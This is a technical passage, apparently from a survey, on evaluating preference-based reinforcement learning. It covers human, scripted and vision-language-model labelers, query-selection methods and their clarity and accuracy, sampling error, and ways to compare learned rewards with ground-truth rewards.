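| All | 70% / 83% | 67% / 83% | 70% / 82% |

The script in the third column skips any pair with a return difference below 5 and flips the labels on 17% of the rest. Its totals are close to the human ones, but it skips close pairs too often and mislabels too many obvious ones. The return differences of its wrong answers add up to about 1,020, compared with 420 for the people, so it would probably make a learning method look less reliable than it would be with these labelers.

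The fitted script answers at each level as often as people did. When it answers, its chance of being right is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} + \frac{1-\lambda}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}$$

where $d$ is the return difference and $\lambda$ is the chance that a labeler answers at random, whatever the difference. At a difference of 50, nearly all the remaining errors come from $\lambda$, so an accuracy of 95% gives $\lambda = 0.1$. The 80% accuracy at a difference of 10 then gives $\beta = 0.16$. The smallest difference played no part in this fit, so it serves as a check: the formula predicts 57% and people scored 60%.

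With real data, it is better to fit both numbers to all the answers at once and test the result on labelers left out of the fit. The estimate of $\beta$ applies only to that reward function, since multiplying every reward by 10 divides $\beta$ by 10. It also applies only to people who received similar instructions, so a script fitted to researchers who label their own clips will imitate researchers rather than other labelers.

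### What is lost when errors ignore content

Even the fitted script uses only each clip's return. It assigns the same error rate to any two pairs of clips with the same return difference, although one difference may come from a visible fall and the other from a motor-torque penalty that nobody can see. The script also generates each error independently, whereas people may repeat the same mistake.

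This matters because independent errors average out. If three labelers are each 83% accurate and err independently, their majority vote is 92% accurate. If all three misjudge the same clips, voting doesn't help. Collecting more answers also averages out random errors. When Cheng and colleagues flipped 30% of answers at random, doubling the number of answers raised their method's return on Walker from 493 to 741 and its success rate at pressing a button from 39% to 80%. If a labeler consistently prefers a level back, more of their answers would only reinforce that preference in the reward model.

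An evaluator can test for shared errors by giving two people the same queries. If each person is wrong 17% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 3% of the queries that both answer. If both are wrong on 10%, their errors probably depend on what the clips show or on how hard the pairs are. Repeating the comparison at each return difference helps distinguish these two causes.

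Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which human errors seem to have differed from random flips. Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 answers to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Almost 40% of the answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task, yet the robot learned to do several backflips in a row. If the errors had been independent flips at that rate, each answer could have carried at most 0.03 bits of information. The total would have been about 3 bits, enough to pick one option out of eight, which seems far too little to specify a backflip. More likely, the students were right about the pairs that mattered most, or they followed a standard of their own that also leads to backflips. This is only one task, but it suggests that a script that flips 40% of its answers at random would have been a poor substitute for these students.

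### Whether results carry over to people

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared human labelers with scripted ones. On simulated robot tasks, human answers ranged from about half as efficient as error-free scripted answers to equally efficient, except on Ant, where people did better. In most Atari games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of scripted answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted answers. Mistakes, disagreements between contractors and an uneven pace of labeling may have contributed to the shortfall.

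In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison. They paid about 100 crowd workers with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning to label behaviour from existing datasets. They gave the workers a task description, standards for judging and five worked examples, and discarded work that scored too low on a set of expert-labeled queries. On a left-turn driving task, this process brought agreement with the experts to 98%. That figure measures agreement with the researchers rather than with a reward function, and the filtering helped to raise it.

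The researchers then trained agents on the ground-truth reward, on scripted labels and on the crowd's labels:

| Test | Ground-truth reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping robots, 9 datasets | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, 6 datasets | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand, 9 datasets | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving, 3 scenarios (success) | 70% | 63% | 71% |
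| Breakout (game score) | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Qbert (game score) | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

The first three rows use a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. They show one training algorithm, IQL, with the simplest reward network.

Crowd labels did about as well as scripted labels on the running robots, slightly worse in the maze and with the robot hand, and better in driving and Atari. Yuan and colleagues suggest that scripted labels are shortsighted, while people take a wider view. This fits the evidence that people judge a segment by where it ends up as well as by the reward it collects.

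Individual results vary widely around the averages. On one hopping dataset, the crowd's labels beat the script's 87 to 70 with the simple reward network but lost 23 to 64 with a transformer, a more complex network. Each figure is an average of only three runs. A comparison on one task with one reward model is therefore weak evidence of whether scripts can replace people.

The averages in the first three rows may also be similar because the labels hardly affect the agents. Those datasets come from D4RL, a collection for training agents from recorded behaviour. Choi and colleagues point out that, in earlier research, some agents trained on D4RL did well even when every reward was zero, random or negative, because the training algorithms discourage them from straying far from the recorded behaviour. Human and scripted labels could therefore produce similar scores even when they disagree.

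Work from 2026 makes this explanation more plausible. Yang and colleagues found that most of the human preferences in two pen-manipulation datasets contradicted the ground truth, and they appear to have used the *Uni-RLHF* labels. In three *Uni-RLHF* datasets, a robot hand twirls a pen. With IQL and the simple reward network, agents trained on the crowd's labels scored 57 and 63 on two of them, against 50 and 60 for agents trained on scripted labels. On the third, which records expert behaviour, they scored 120 against 133. If Yang and colleagues examined the labels for the first two, an agent can match or beat one trained on scripted labels even though most of its own labels contradict the reward. Ties may account for some of the contradictions, but either way the agent's score is a poor check on the labels.

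Choi and colleagues built new datasets on which a wrong reward should lead to a bad policy. They also tested whether the ranking of methods holds when a person answers the queries. One co-author gave 200 answers per method on a button-pressing task. Agents succeeded 78% of the time with their method, LiRE, 41% with an earlier method that builds short ranked lists, and 38% with ordinary pairwise learning. Scripted answers had produced the same order on a different dataset for the same task. The agreement is encouraging, but it rests on one labeler, who had helped design the winning method. In the crowd-sourced experiment in *Subspace Inference*, choosing queries by uncertainty never beat choosing them at random, which shows that an advantage found with scripted answers can disappear with human ones.

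### AI models as labelers

A vision-language model can label clips without access to the ground-truth reward, so researchers can check its answers against that reward as they would a person's. Wang and colleagues did this in *RL-VLM-F*, where the model could also answer that it had no preference. They left those pairs out of training. They sorted pairs of images into ten bins by the difference in task progress and plotted the shares of right, wrong and no-preference answers in each bin. As the difference grew, right answers generally became more common and the other two less common.

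These shares give a clarity ratio and an accuracy for each bin. But a model that compares single images can't measure speed, so good results on the position of a cube don't imply good results on a running cheetah.

The order of the images can also affect the answer. Suppose a model can tell the images apart in 60% of pairs and is right about 90% of those, but answers "second" for all the rest. If the software randomizes the order, the model picks the second image 70% of the time. Its accuracy is 74%, and its clarity is 100% because it never reports having no preference. Asking about every pair in both orders reveals the bias, because the model contradicts itself whenever it can't tell the images apart. Keeping only the consistent answers gives a clarity of 60% and an accuracy of 90%, which describes the model much better.

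*SPEAR* (2026) reports order bias in models used as labelers and predicts which pairs a model can distinguish. Such predictions could reduce the number of pairs that need a second question with the order swapped, but an evaluator would still have to swap the order of some pairs to check the predictions.

A model asked the same question three times is likely to repeat its mistakes, so its answers are less independent than those of three people. Its error rates may also differ from those of a newer model or change with a reworded prompt. The results in *RL-VLM-F* come from models available in 2024, so anyone using a current model should first have it label a sample of pairs with known answers, and report the model's version and prompt alongside its clarity and accuracy.

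## Comparing query-selection methods by clarity and accuracy

A dataset of 1,000 segments can be paired into 499,500 possible queries, and a labeler may answer only a few hundred, so every learning method needs a rule for choosing which pairs to show. The simplest rule is to choose at random. Many methods instead choose pairs whose answer the reward model can't yet predict, and some newer ones are also designed to avoid pairs that people can't tell apart. These rules can be compared by clarity and accuracy, but both depend heavily on how hard the chosen queries are, and the easiest queries aren't always the most useful.

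### Disagreement among reward models

A common method is to train several reward models on the same answers and ask the labeler about the pairs on which the models disagree most. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues use three models. They draw a large batch of random pairs, have each model predict the probability that the labeler will prefer A, and query the pairs whose predictions have the highest variance. For example, predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have a variance of 0.107, while 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 have one of 0.002.

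In *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues argue that this rule tends to pick pairs with similar returns, which are the pairs people find hardest. Their Proposition 1 makes four assumptions:

- Each model's estimate of a segment's return follows a normal distribution centred on the true return.
- The standard deviation of the estimates, $c$, is the same for every segment.
- Errors are independent between models and between the two segments.
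- Each model turns its two estimates into a prediction with the Bradley–Terry formula.

Write $d$ for the true return difference and $\hat d$ for a model's estimate of it. The proof has three steps.

1. The difference between two independent normal estimates is also normal, so $\hat d$ has mean $d$ and variance $2c^2$.
2. The model's prediction is $\sigma(\hat d)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Its variance has no exact formula, so the proof replaces the S-shaped curve $\sigma$ with a similar curve based on the normal distribution. This gives

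$$\mu \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{d}{t}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{variance} \approx \mu(1-\mu)\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right) \qquad\qquad t = \sqrt{1+\frac{\pi c^2}{4}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction.

3. Since $t$ doesn't depend on $d$, only $\mu(1-\mu)$ changes with the return difference. It is largest when $\mu = \tfrac12$, which happens at $d = 0$, and it shrinks as $d$ grows.

With $c = 2$, the formulas give:

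| True return difference | Average prediction | Variance between models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.004 |

The result depends on the models' predictions being equally uncertain for every segment. If the models were trained on many segments like those in one pair, $c$ might be 0.5 for that pair, and its variance would be only 0.021 even with equal returns. The rule would then select a pair unlike the training data, with $c = 2$ and a return difference of 5, over that one.

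The independence assumption also fails for clips that look alike. If two clips are identical, each model gives both the same return and predicts 0.5, so the models don't disagree, even though the formula gives the maximum variance. Disagreement therefore favours pairs with similar returns, which may still look different. The proposition doesn't apply early in training, when the estimates aren't yet centred on the true returns.

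### Selecting pairs that are easier to tell apart

S-EPOA starts by training the agent, without any reward, to perform many distinct behaviours, which the paper calls skills. A second network then estimates the return of each skill under the current reward model. When the software considers a pair of segments from two skills, it computes

$$\text{score} = (1 + \text{gap between the skills' estimated returns}) \times (1 + \text{disagreement})$$

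after scaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1. A pair with full disagreement and a gap of 0.1 scores 2.2. A pair with half the disagreement and a gap of 0.8 scores 2.7, so the software asks about that one first.

CLARIFY uses the labeler's skips to train a network that maps each segment to a point in space. Training pushes the two segments of a query apart if the labeler answered it and pulls them together if the labeler skipped it. A second training objective groups preferred segments together and rejected segments together. CLARIFY then calculates how often past queries were clear at each distance between segments, and keeps more candidate pairs from the distances where queries were more often clear.

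For example, suppose past queries were clear 80%, 60% and 40% of the time at long, medium and short distances. CLARIFY's formula gives these distances weights of about 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so it still keeps a few doubtful pairs. It then applies the older rule to the remaining pairs, picking those with the most disagreement.

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, select queries by the robot's movement instead. Their rule keeps pairs in which the arm moves a lot, then selects those in which it moves in different directions. Neither step needs labels. The paper reports higher success rates but no clarity ratio or human accuracy. In its main experiments, a script labels the pairs without mistakes, so the improvement there can't come from fewer labelling errors and is not evidence that people find the queries easier.

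### Reported gains in clarity and accuracy

Mu and colleagues first counted clear queries with a script that skips pairs whose returns differ by less than a threshold. They compared CLARIFY with OPRL, which selects queries by disagreement, and with MR and Preference Transformer, which presumably select them at random.

| Share of clear queries | CLARIFY | OPRL | MR | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
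| Dial-turn | 76.33% | 31.67% | 46.95% | 43.90% |
| Hammer | 62.67% | 12.67% | 50.33% | 49.33% |
| Sweep-into | 68.67% | 25.60% | 36.67% | 31.67% |
| Walker-walk | 46.86% | 15.64% | 36.28% | 37.90% |

OPRL has the lowest share of clear queries on every task, as we would expect from Proposition 1. On hammer, OPRL, which selects queries by disagreement, had about a quarter as many clear queries as MR.

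The gains in *S-EPOA* are smaller and harder to interpret. In its scripted test, the share of distinguishable queries rose from 33% to 48% on cheetah-run and from 24% to 46% on walker-run, but only from 36% to 38% on quadruped-walk and from 25% to 29% on quadruped-run. The script counts a pair as distinguishable if the returns of the two whole trajectories differ enough. S-EPOA's score includes an estimate of almost the same quantity, so the test favours S-EPOA by design. Mu and colleagues report, though, that human labels also matched the ground truth more often on S-EPOA's queries than on those of three other methods.

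The main comparison with human labels comes from the walker-walk task in *CLARIFY*, where the authors themselves answered the queries. If we assume that accuracy refers to answered queries, the published averages convert into approximate counts per 100 queries shown:

| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Query clarity | 63.33% | 53.33% |
| Label accuracy | 87.08% | 66.67% |
| Right answers per 100 queries | 55 | 36 |
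| Wrong answers per 100 queries | 8 | 18 |
| Skips per 100 queries | 37 | 47 |
| Trained agent's return | 420.75 | 265.91 |

With the same number of queries, CLARIFY collected about 50% more correct labels than OPRL and less than half as many incorrect ones. Most of the difference comes from accuracy. If OPRL's clarity had risen to 63.33% while its accuracy stayed at 66.67%, it would have collected 42 correct labels and 21 incorrect ones. Both agents did much worse than those trained on 200 scripted queries, which scored 796 with CLARIFY and 646 with OPRL.

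### The effect of an easier mix of queries

Because accuracy depends on the mix of return differences, a gap this large can arise even if the labeler is equally skilled on both methods' queries. A labeler who is right on 95% of queries with large differences and 60% of those with small ones scores 88% when large differences make up 80% of the answered queries, and 67% when they make up 20%. These figures almost exactly match human labelers' accuracies on queries from CLARIFY and OPRL. The match may be a coincidence, since the paper doesn't report the return differences of those queries.

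CLARIFY's gain in accuracy is real, since the method is meant to find easier queries. Higher accuracy means that the labels contain fewer errors, but it doesn't mean that people judge better when they use CLARIFY or that each label improves the reward model more.

The mix affects clarity too. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, tested five vision-language models on pairs of images taken from a recording of a robot doing a task. When the images were 1 to 5 frames apart, the models answered 24.1% of queries on average, with an accuracy of 61.5%. At more than 30 frames apart, they answered 71.7%, with an accuracy of 99.7%. Imagine two selection methods that use these models as labelers, one asking mostly about distant frames and the other mostly about close ones:

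| | Mostly distant | Mostly close | Either method, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distant pairs | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Clarity | 62% | 34% | 48% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 78% | 90% |

The last column shows how to remove the effect of the mix. The evaluator sorts each method's queries into bands by return difference (or, here, by frame gap) and measures clarity $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$ in each band. Then the evaluator chooses one set of shares $w_k$, such as half distant and half close, and applies it to both methods:

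$$\text{clarity} = \sum_k w_k c_k \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k c_k}$$

The accuracy formula includes $c_k$ because a band with many skips contributes few answers. In this example, reweighting removes the whole gap between the methods. When a gap remains, one method may be choosing pairs that are easier to judge for a reason other than return difference, such as a clearly visible fall.

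Reweighting works only if both methods select enough queries in every band. If CLARIFY selected three queries with small return differences, one different answer would change its accuracy in that band by 33 percentage points. The evaluator should report the original figures alongside the reweighted ones, because the original figures describe the labels the reward model receives.

### Using a shared pool of queries

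Methods can also differ because they choose from different behaviour. S-EPOA's pretraining gives its agent more varied movements, so even random pairs from that agent may be easier to tell apart. On quadruped-run, Mu and colleagues found that this pretraining improved the agent's performance whether they selected queries by S-EPOA's score or by disagreement, and that using the score improved it further. S-EPOA also learned faster than other methods when the script made no errors, so its advantage can't come only from avoiding mistaken labels.

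With a shared pool, the evaluator fixes a set of candidate queries and has people respond to each one once, recording skips as well as labels. Each method then chooses queries from the pool and receives the stored responses. Two methods that choose the same query get the same response, so any difference in clarity or accuracy must come from which queries they choose. If people labeled the pool in random order, fatigue and changes in judgment can't favour one method either.

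At the pace of the 2017 backflip experiment, labelling a pool of 1,000 queries would take a little over an hour. The evaluator can then reuse the labels for any number of training runs. Random selection from the pool gives a baseline whose expected clarity equals that of the whole pool.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a similar design to compare selection methods on preferences between chatbot answers. The labels are fixed, each method requests them in batches of 50, and the results are averaged over 50 runs with different training and test splits. One method that does not use the labels already collected did well early but improved little afterwards. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. A comparison at a single budget could favour either method, so the evaluator should plot results against the number of queries shown.

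A shared pool can't include behaviour that an agent would discover only by training on its own earlier answers. It may also contain few of the rare pairs that a method would find in a full dataset. The pool therefore tests only the selection rule, and the evaluator still needs ordinary training runs to test the complete method.

### Whether clearer queries are better

Evidence comparing query-selection methods is mixed. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared selection rules on a walking four-legged robot, using 2,000 queries and a script that answered "equal" when two segments had similar returns. Rules based on uncertainty led to more "equal" answers than random selection but produced agents with higher returns. Rules designed to cover a wide variety of segments did no better than random selection.

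In a more direct test in *CLARIFY*, Mu and colleagues replaced their usual selection step with one that always chose the pairs most likely to be clear. The success rate fell from 77.50% to 61.33% on dial-turn and from 68.00% to 48.60% on sweep-into. They suggest that the clearest queries were too similar to one another. OPRL reached 57.33% and 61.00% on the same tasks, despite its low share of clear queries.

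OPRL also beat Preference Transformer on all four tasks in the table of clear queries, although Preference Transformer had more clear queries on every task. This comparison is less controlled because the two methods use different reward networks. A comparison with MR would be better controlled, but the paper gives conflicting figures for MR. Its success rate on dial-turn with 1,000 queries is 14.46% in one table and 57.33% in another.

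By contrast, Wu and colleagues found in a drawer-opening experiment that avoiding unclear queries mattered more than seeking uncertain ones. Their labeler was a script that imitated how often the five vision-language models declined to answer and how often they were wrong.

| Selection rule | Success halfway through training | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1% | 14.0% |
| Uncertainty only | 3.3% | 21.0% |
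| Ease of telling the pair apart only | 21.9% | 69.7% |
| Both | 58.4% | 80.7% |

Much of the disagreement with B-Pref is probably due to how the two scripted labelers handle close pairs. B-Pref's script correctly labels them as ties, so the reward model can still learn that the two returns are similar. The script in *SPEAR* usually gives no answer on a close pair, and it is often wrong when it does answer. A rule that selects close pairs therefore works much less well with the *SPEAR* script. Human labelers probably fall somewhere between the two scripts.

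Wu and colleagues also compared their method with random selection using a real vision-language model. To reach a 30% success rate, their method needed 960 queries and random selection needed 1,640. Counting only the queries that the model answered, their method needed 676 and random selection needed 729. Nearly all the savings came from the model answering a larger share of the queries, and each answer was only slightly more useful.

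The gain from choosing queries carefully may also be small. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains agents on several objectives at once, chose the most uncertain pairs from a candidate set ten times the required size. This improved performance only modestly over random selection, and the amount of behaviour shown in each query mattered more.

### Answerability and information

The ideal query is easy for the labeler to answer but hard for the reward model to predict. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, express this as

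$$\text{information gain} = \underbrace{H(\text{answer})}_{\text{learner's uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\text{average of } H(\text{answer} \mid \text{reward})}_{\text{labeler's uncertainty}}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for an even chance, 0.29 for a 95% chance and 0 for a certainty. The first term is high when the learner can't predict the answer. The second is high when the answer would be hard to predict even from the labeler's exact preferences, because the labeler would hesitate.

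Suppose the learner is considering two possible reward functions and thinks they are equally likely. The table gives the probability that the labeler would choose segment A under each:

| Query | Under reward 1 | Under reward 2 | Learner's uncertainty | Labeler's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Obvious | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
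| Slight conflict | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Clear conflict | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The near-tie is a poor query because the labeler can't answer it reliably. The obvious query is also poor, since the learner can already predict the answer. A selection rule based only on the learner's uncertainty can't distinguish the near-tie from the clear conflict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal, a popular selection rule at the time, gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical clips. Information gain gives that pair its lowest score.

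The user study compared information gain with volume removal. Fifteen people answered queries about simulated tasks and 12 about a real robot, and each person saw 15 queries from each method in random order. People rated the information-gain queries as easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour that resulted from them. The study didn't include random queries, so it doesn't show how much easier the information-gain queries were than random ones. In simulations with a known reward, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection.

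Easy queries are likely to become less useful during training. At first, the reward model can't predict whether a person will prefer walking to falling, so the answer to an easy query can improve it a lot. Once it has learned the large differences, most of the answers it can't predict are about close pairs. A method that keeps choosing the clearest pairs will then score high on clarity and accuracy while collecting answers the model could already predict.

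Clarity and accuracy give only an upper limit on how much a reward model can learn from a set of labels. An answer that is right with probability $a$ carries at most $1 - H(a)$ bits about which segment is better, if errors are independent. For the human labels on walker-walk, multiplying this limit by clarity gives 0.28 bits per query for CLARIFY and 0.04 for OPRL. But the labels provide this much new information only if the reward model could not already predict the answers better than chance. To check this, the evaluator can save the model's prediction before each answer and report how often it was correct.

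The formula also needs a good model of when people hesitate. A model in which people notice every small return difference will rate hard queries as easy. Wu and colleagues address this by training a network to predict the probability that the labeler will answer, then multiplying it by the estimated information gain. A pair with a 30% chance of an answer and a gain of 0.7 scores 0.21, which is lower than the 0.27 for a pair with a 90% chance and a gain of 0.3.

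### Sampling error with 60 and 300 queries

Mu and colleagues describe 100 human labels in each of three runs per method, or 300 per method. But the clarity figures appear to come from 20 queries per run. CLARIFY's average of 63.33% with a spread of 8.50 fits runs of 55%, 60% and 75%, and OPRL's 53.33% with a spread of 6.24 fits runs of 45%, 55% and 60%. All six values are multiples of 5%, which 20 queries would always produce but 100 would be unlikely to. The paper does describe another human experiment with 20 labels per run, so sampling error is worth calculating for both 300 and 60 labels per method.

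For a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In the clarity estimate, $n$ counts every query shown, but in the accuracy estimate it counts only those answered, so accuracy is less certain than it would be if people had answered every query.

| | 60 queries per method | 300 queries per method |
|---|---|---|
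| CLARIFY's clarity | 51% to 76% | 58% to 69% |
| OPRL's clarity | 41% to 66% | 48% to 59% |
| Gap in clarity | −8 to 28 points | 2 to 18 points |
| CLARIFY's accuracy | 76% to 98% | 82% to 92% |
| OPRL's accuracy | 50% to 83% | 59% to 74% |
| Gap in accuracy | 1 to 40 points | 12 to 29 points |

With 60 queries, the gap in clarity could easily be due to chance, and the confidence interval for the gap in accuracy only just excludes zero. With 300, both gaps would be convincing if the queries were independent. The simple formula is unreliable for small samples with proportions near 100%, where the Wilson interval is better. For CLARIFY's accuracy on 38 answers, the Wilson interval is 73% to 94%.

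An evaluator needs about 380 independent queries per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two methods whose true clarity rates are 63% and 53%.

### Clustering by run and labeler

Queries from the same run are rarely independent. The reward model chooses them in batches, and a bad early batch can lead to poor choices for the rest of the run. Answers from the same labeler are also related, since people differ in how readily they skip. If $m$ queries come from each run and their outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the sample is worth fewer independent queries by a factor of

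$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 100 queries per run and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 5.95, so 300 queries give about as much information as 50 independent ones. The interval for the gap in clarity then widens from [2, 18] points to about [−9, 29]. Adding runs or labelers would narrow it much more than adding queries to the same three runs, which would have very little effect.

The paper's "±" figures don't solve this problem. The 8.50 after CLARIFY's clarity is a standard deviation, which measures how much the three runs differed. A confidence interval describes how far their average may be from the long-run average. With three runs, a 95% interval based on the usual *t* distribution is about three times as wide as the published spread, which gives 63% ± 26 points for CLARIFY's clarity and 53% ± 19 for OPRL's.

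Treating each run as one observation gives these intervals for the differences between the methods:

| CLARIFY minus OPRL | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 10 points | −12 to 32 |
| Accuracy | 20 points | −3 to 44 |
| Agent's return | 155 | 24 to 285 |

The return is the only one of the three whose interval excludes zero. These intervals are rough because they assume normality, which can't be checked with three runs, but they still show the uncertainty much better than the published spreads do. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues took a better approach, running each experiment ten times and calculating 95% intervals by resampling the runs.

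Resampling has to match how the evaluator collected the data. If ten people each label queries from both methods, the evaluator should calculate the gap between methods for each person, then resample people. This cancels out much of the difference between cautious and confident labelers. If a single person labels everything, adding queries cannot show whether the result would hold for someone else.

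## Comparing the learned reward with the known one

Clarity and accuracy describe the labeler's answers, but the agent trains on the reward model fitted to those answers. Because a benchmark has a ground-truth reward, an evaluator can compare the reward model with it directly. The tests below are ordered from the quickest, a plot that takes minutes, to the slowest, a full set of training runs.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
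|---|---|---|
| Plot of both rewards along a run | High reward for a visible failure | Behaviour outside the plotted runs |
| Correlation over steps or episodes | Broad disagreement | Equivalence between rewards that look different |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | Segments in the wrong order | Errors on behaviour outside the dataset |
| Rank agreement over trajectories | Whole runs in the wrong order | A few serious errors at the top |
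| Reward distance (EPIC, DARD, STARC) | Differences that affect policies | Errors on transitions outside the sample |
| Return of a policy trained on the learned reward | Bad behaviour in the test environment | Reward errors that training happens to hide |

### Why raw differences mislead

Subtracting one reward from the other at every step fails as a comparison because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by a positive number never changes which policy is best. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it either when all episodes have the same length, and preferences over equal-length segments leave that constant undetermined.

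The scale of a learned reward is also little guide to the task. With error-free labels, the loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so the network needs some way to limit them. Lee and colleagues use a tanh function to keep each output between −1 and 1, which guarantees a large raw difference from any ground-truth reward that ranges from 0 to 10.

Potential-based shaping is harder to spot. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, the shaped reward is

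$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. Over a long episode, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state. Nothing the agent does can change where it started, so the best policy stays the same.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of three rooms, A, B and C. At each step it stays put or moves to a neighbouring room, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever the step ends in C. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and give C a potential of −2 and the other rooms 0.

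| Move | Ground-truth reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Any move within or between A and B | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | 1 | −0.8 |
| C to C | 1 | 1.2 |
| C to B | 0 | 2 |

Across the seven possible moves, the two rewards have a correlation of −0.10, yet the best policy under both is to go to C and stay there. The shaped reward looks like a reward for avoiding C, because it penalizes entering C and is highest for leaving it. But under the shaped reward, a robot in C gets a discounted total of 12 by staying and only 11 by stepping out and coming back.

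Segment preferences can sometimes distinguish these two rewards. A robot that enters C and stays for a step collects 2 under the ground truth and 0.4 under the shaped reward. One that leaves C and waits in B collects 0 under the ground truth and 2 under the shaped reward. A labeler who adds up the ground-truth reward prefers the robot that enters C, which is evidence against the shaped reward. A labeler who judges by regret would give the same answer under both rewards.

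### Plots and correlations

Plotting both rewards along the same run is the quickest check. Lee and colleagues did this for agents trained with error-free scripted labels on Sweep Into and Walker, and judged the curves reasonably well aligned apart from their scale. Because these agents were trained to maximise the learned reward, their runs could reveal behaviour that it scores too high, but are less likely to include good behaviour that it scores too low.

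It helps to plot the learned reward for a failed attempt next to that for a successful one. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for a real robot arm that had to lift a banana. A reward model trained on five human labels gave sensible values on the successful attempt but high rewards to steps 11 to 20 of the failed one. The paper's method uses a pretrained video model to generate extra labels for unlabeled clips, and the resulting reward clearly separated the two attempts. Agents trained on this reward succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 of 10 for agents trained on the reward from human labels alone.

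A scatter plot of learned against true reward covers more behaviour. Luu and colleagues made one for a simulated door-opening task and found a much stronger correlation with the extra labels than without them. The success rate was 84% with the extra labels and 37% without. A higher correlation can therefore go with a better agent, but the corridor example shows that a low one doesn't prove the reward is bad.

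Correlating the returns of whole episodes removes most of the shaping, but the potential of the starting state remains. If episodes start in different places, this term varies and can outweigh the rest of the return. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* with an agent that moves along a line from a random starting point. Episode returns from two rewards that differed only by shaping had a correlation of about 0.37. Starting every episode in the same state fixes much of the problem, though the returns of short episodes that end in different states can still include a shaping term.

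### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The evaluator can also set some queries aside, train the reward model on the rest, and count how often the model gives the higher summed reward to the better segment. This count does not depend on the learned reward's scale or, for equal-length segments, on any added constant. It works best when the held-out queries come from trajectories that are not in the training set, because the model may otherwise have been trained on one of the two segments.

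"Better" can mean the segment the labeler chose or the one with the higher ground-truth return, and the two answer keys test different things. If the labels are 85% accurate, a reward model that ranks every pair perfectly will match only 85% of them. More generally, a model with true accuracy $m$ matches labels of accuracy $a$ at a rate of

$$m\,a + (1-m)(1-a)$$

if their errors are independent. A model that is right on 95% of pairs would match 81.5% of these labels. A model that matches 90% of them hasn't done better than perfect. It has learned to reproduce some of the labeler's mistakes, and scoring the same pairs by ground truth will show which ones.

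Even high held-out accuracy is measured only on the kind of behaviour in the dataset. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that training an agent on the learned reward necessarily moves the agent beyond that behaviour. Accuracy also gives every pair equal weight and can mark a harmlessly shaped reward as wrong, as it would in the corridor.

### Rank agreement over whole trajectories

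The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient applies the same idea to complete runs from one starting state. It ranks the runs by return under each reward and computes Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Without ties, a tau of 0.85 means 92.5% of pairs are in the same order under both rewards.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses this coefficient as its main measure. Its method, EARS, asks for preferences between imagined trajectories, described only by totals such as the number of critical cases in a pandemic. The paper compares the resulting rewards with the ground truth on 500 real trajectories per task. When a language model labeled the preferences from a realistic written description of the goal, EARS scored 0.85 on one version of an insulin-dosing task.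 Asking a language model to write the reward function from the same description gave 0.27, or agreement on about 64% of pairs. On one version of a traffic task, both approaches scored 0.20 or below even with a very detailed description.

The paper avoids training policies for this comparison because training takes a lot of compute on these tasks, and their long episodes and continuous states make finding an optimal policy intractable. The coefficient also tests how a reward ranks all the trajectories, while a trained policy shows only what the reward ranks highest.

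Because the coefficient covers all pairs equally, it can hide errors at the top of the ranking, which matter most when an agent is trained on the reward. Suppose a learned reward orders 500 trajectories perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. Only 499 of the 124,750 pairs are wrong, so the coefficient is 0.992, but an agent that maximizes this reward will aim for the worst behaviour in the set. The evaluator should therefore check the highest-ranked trajectories separately.

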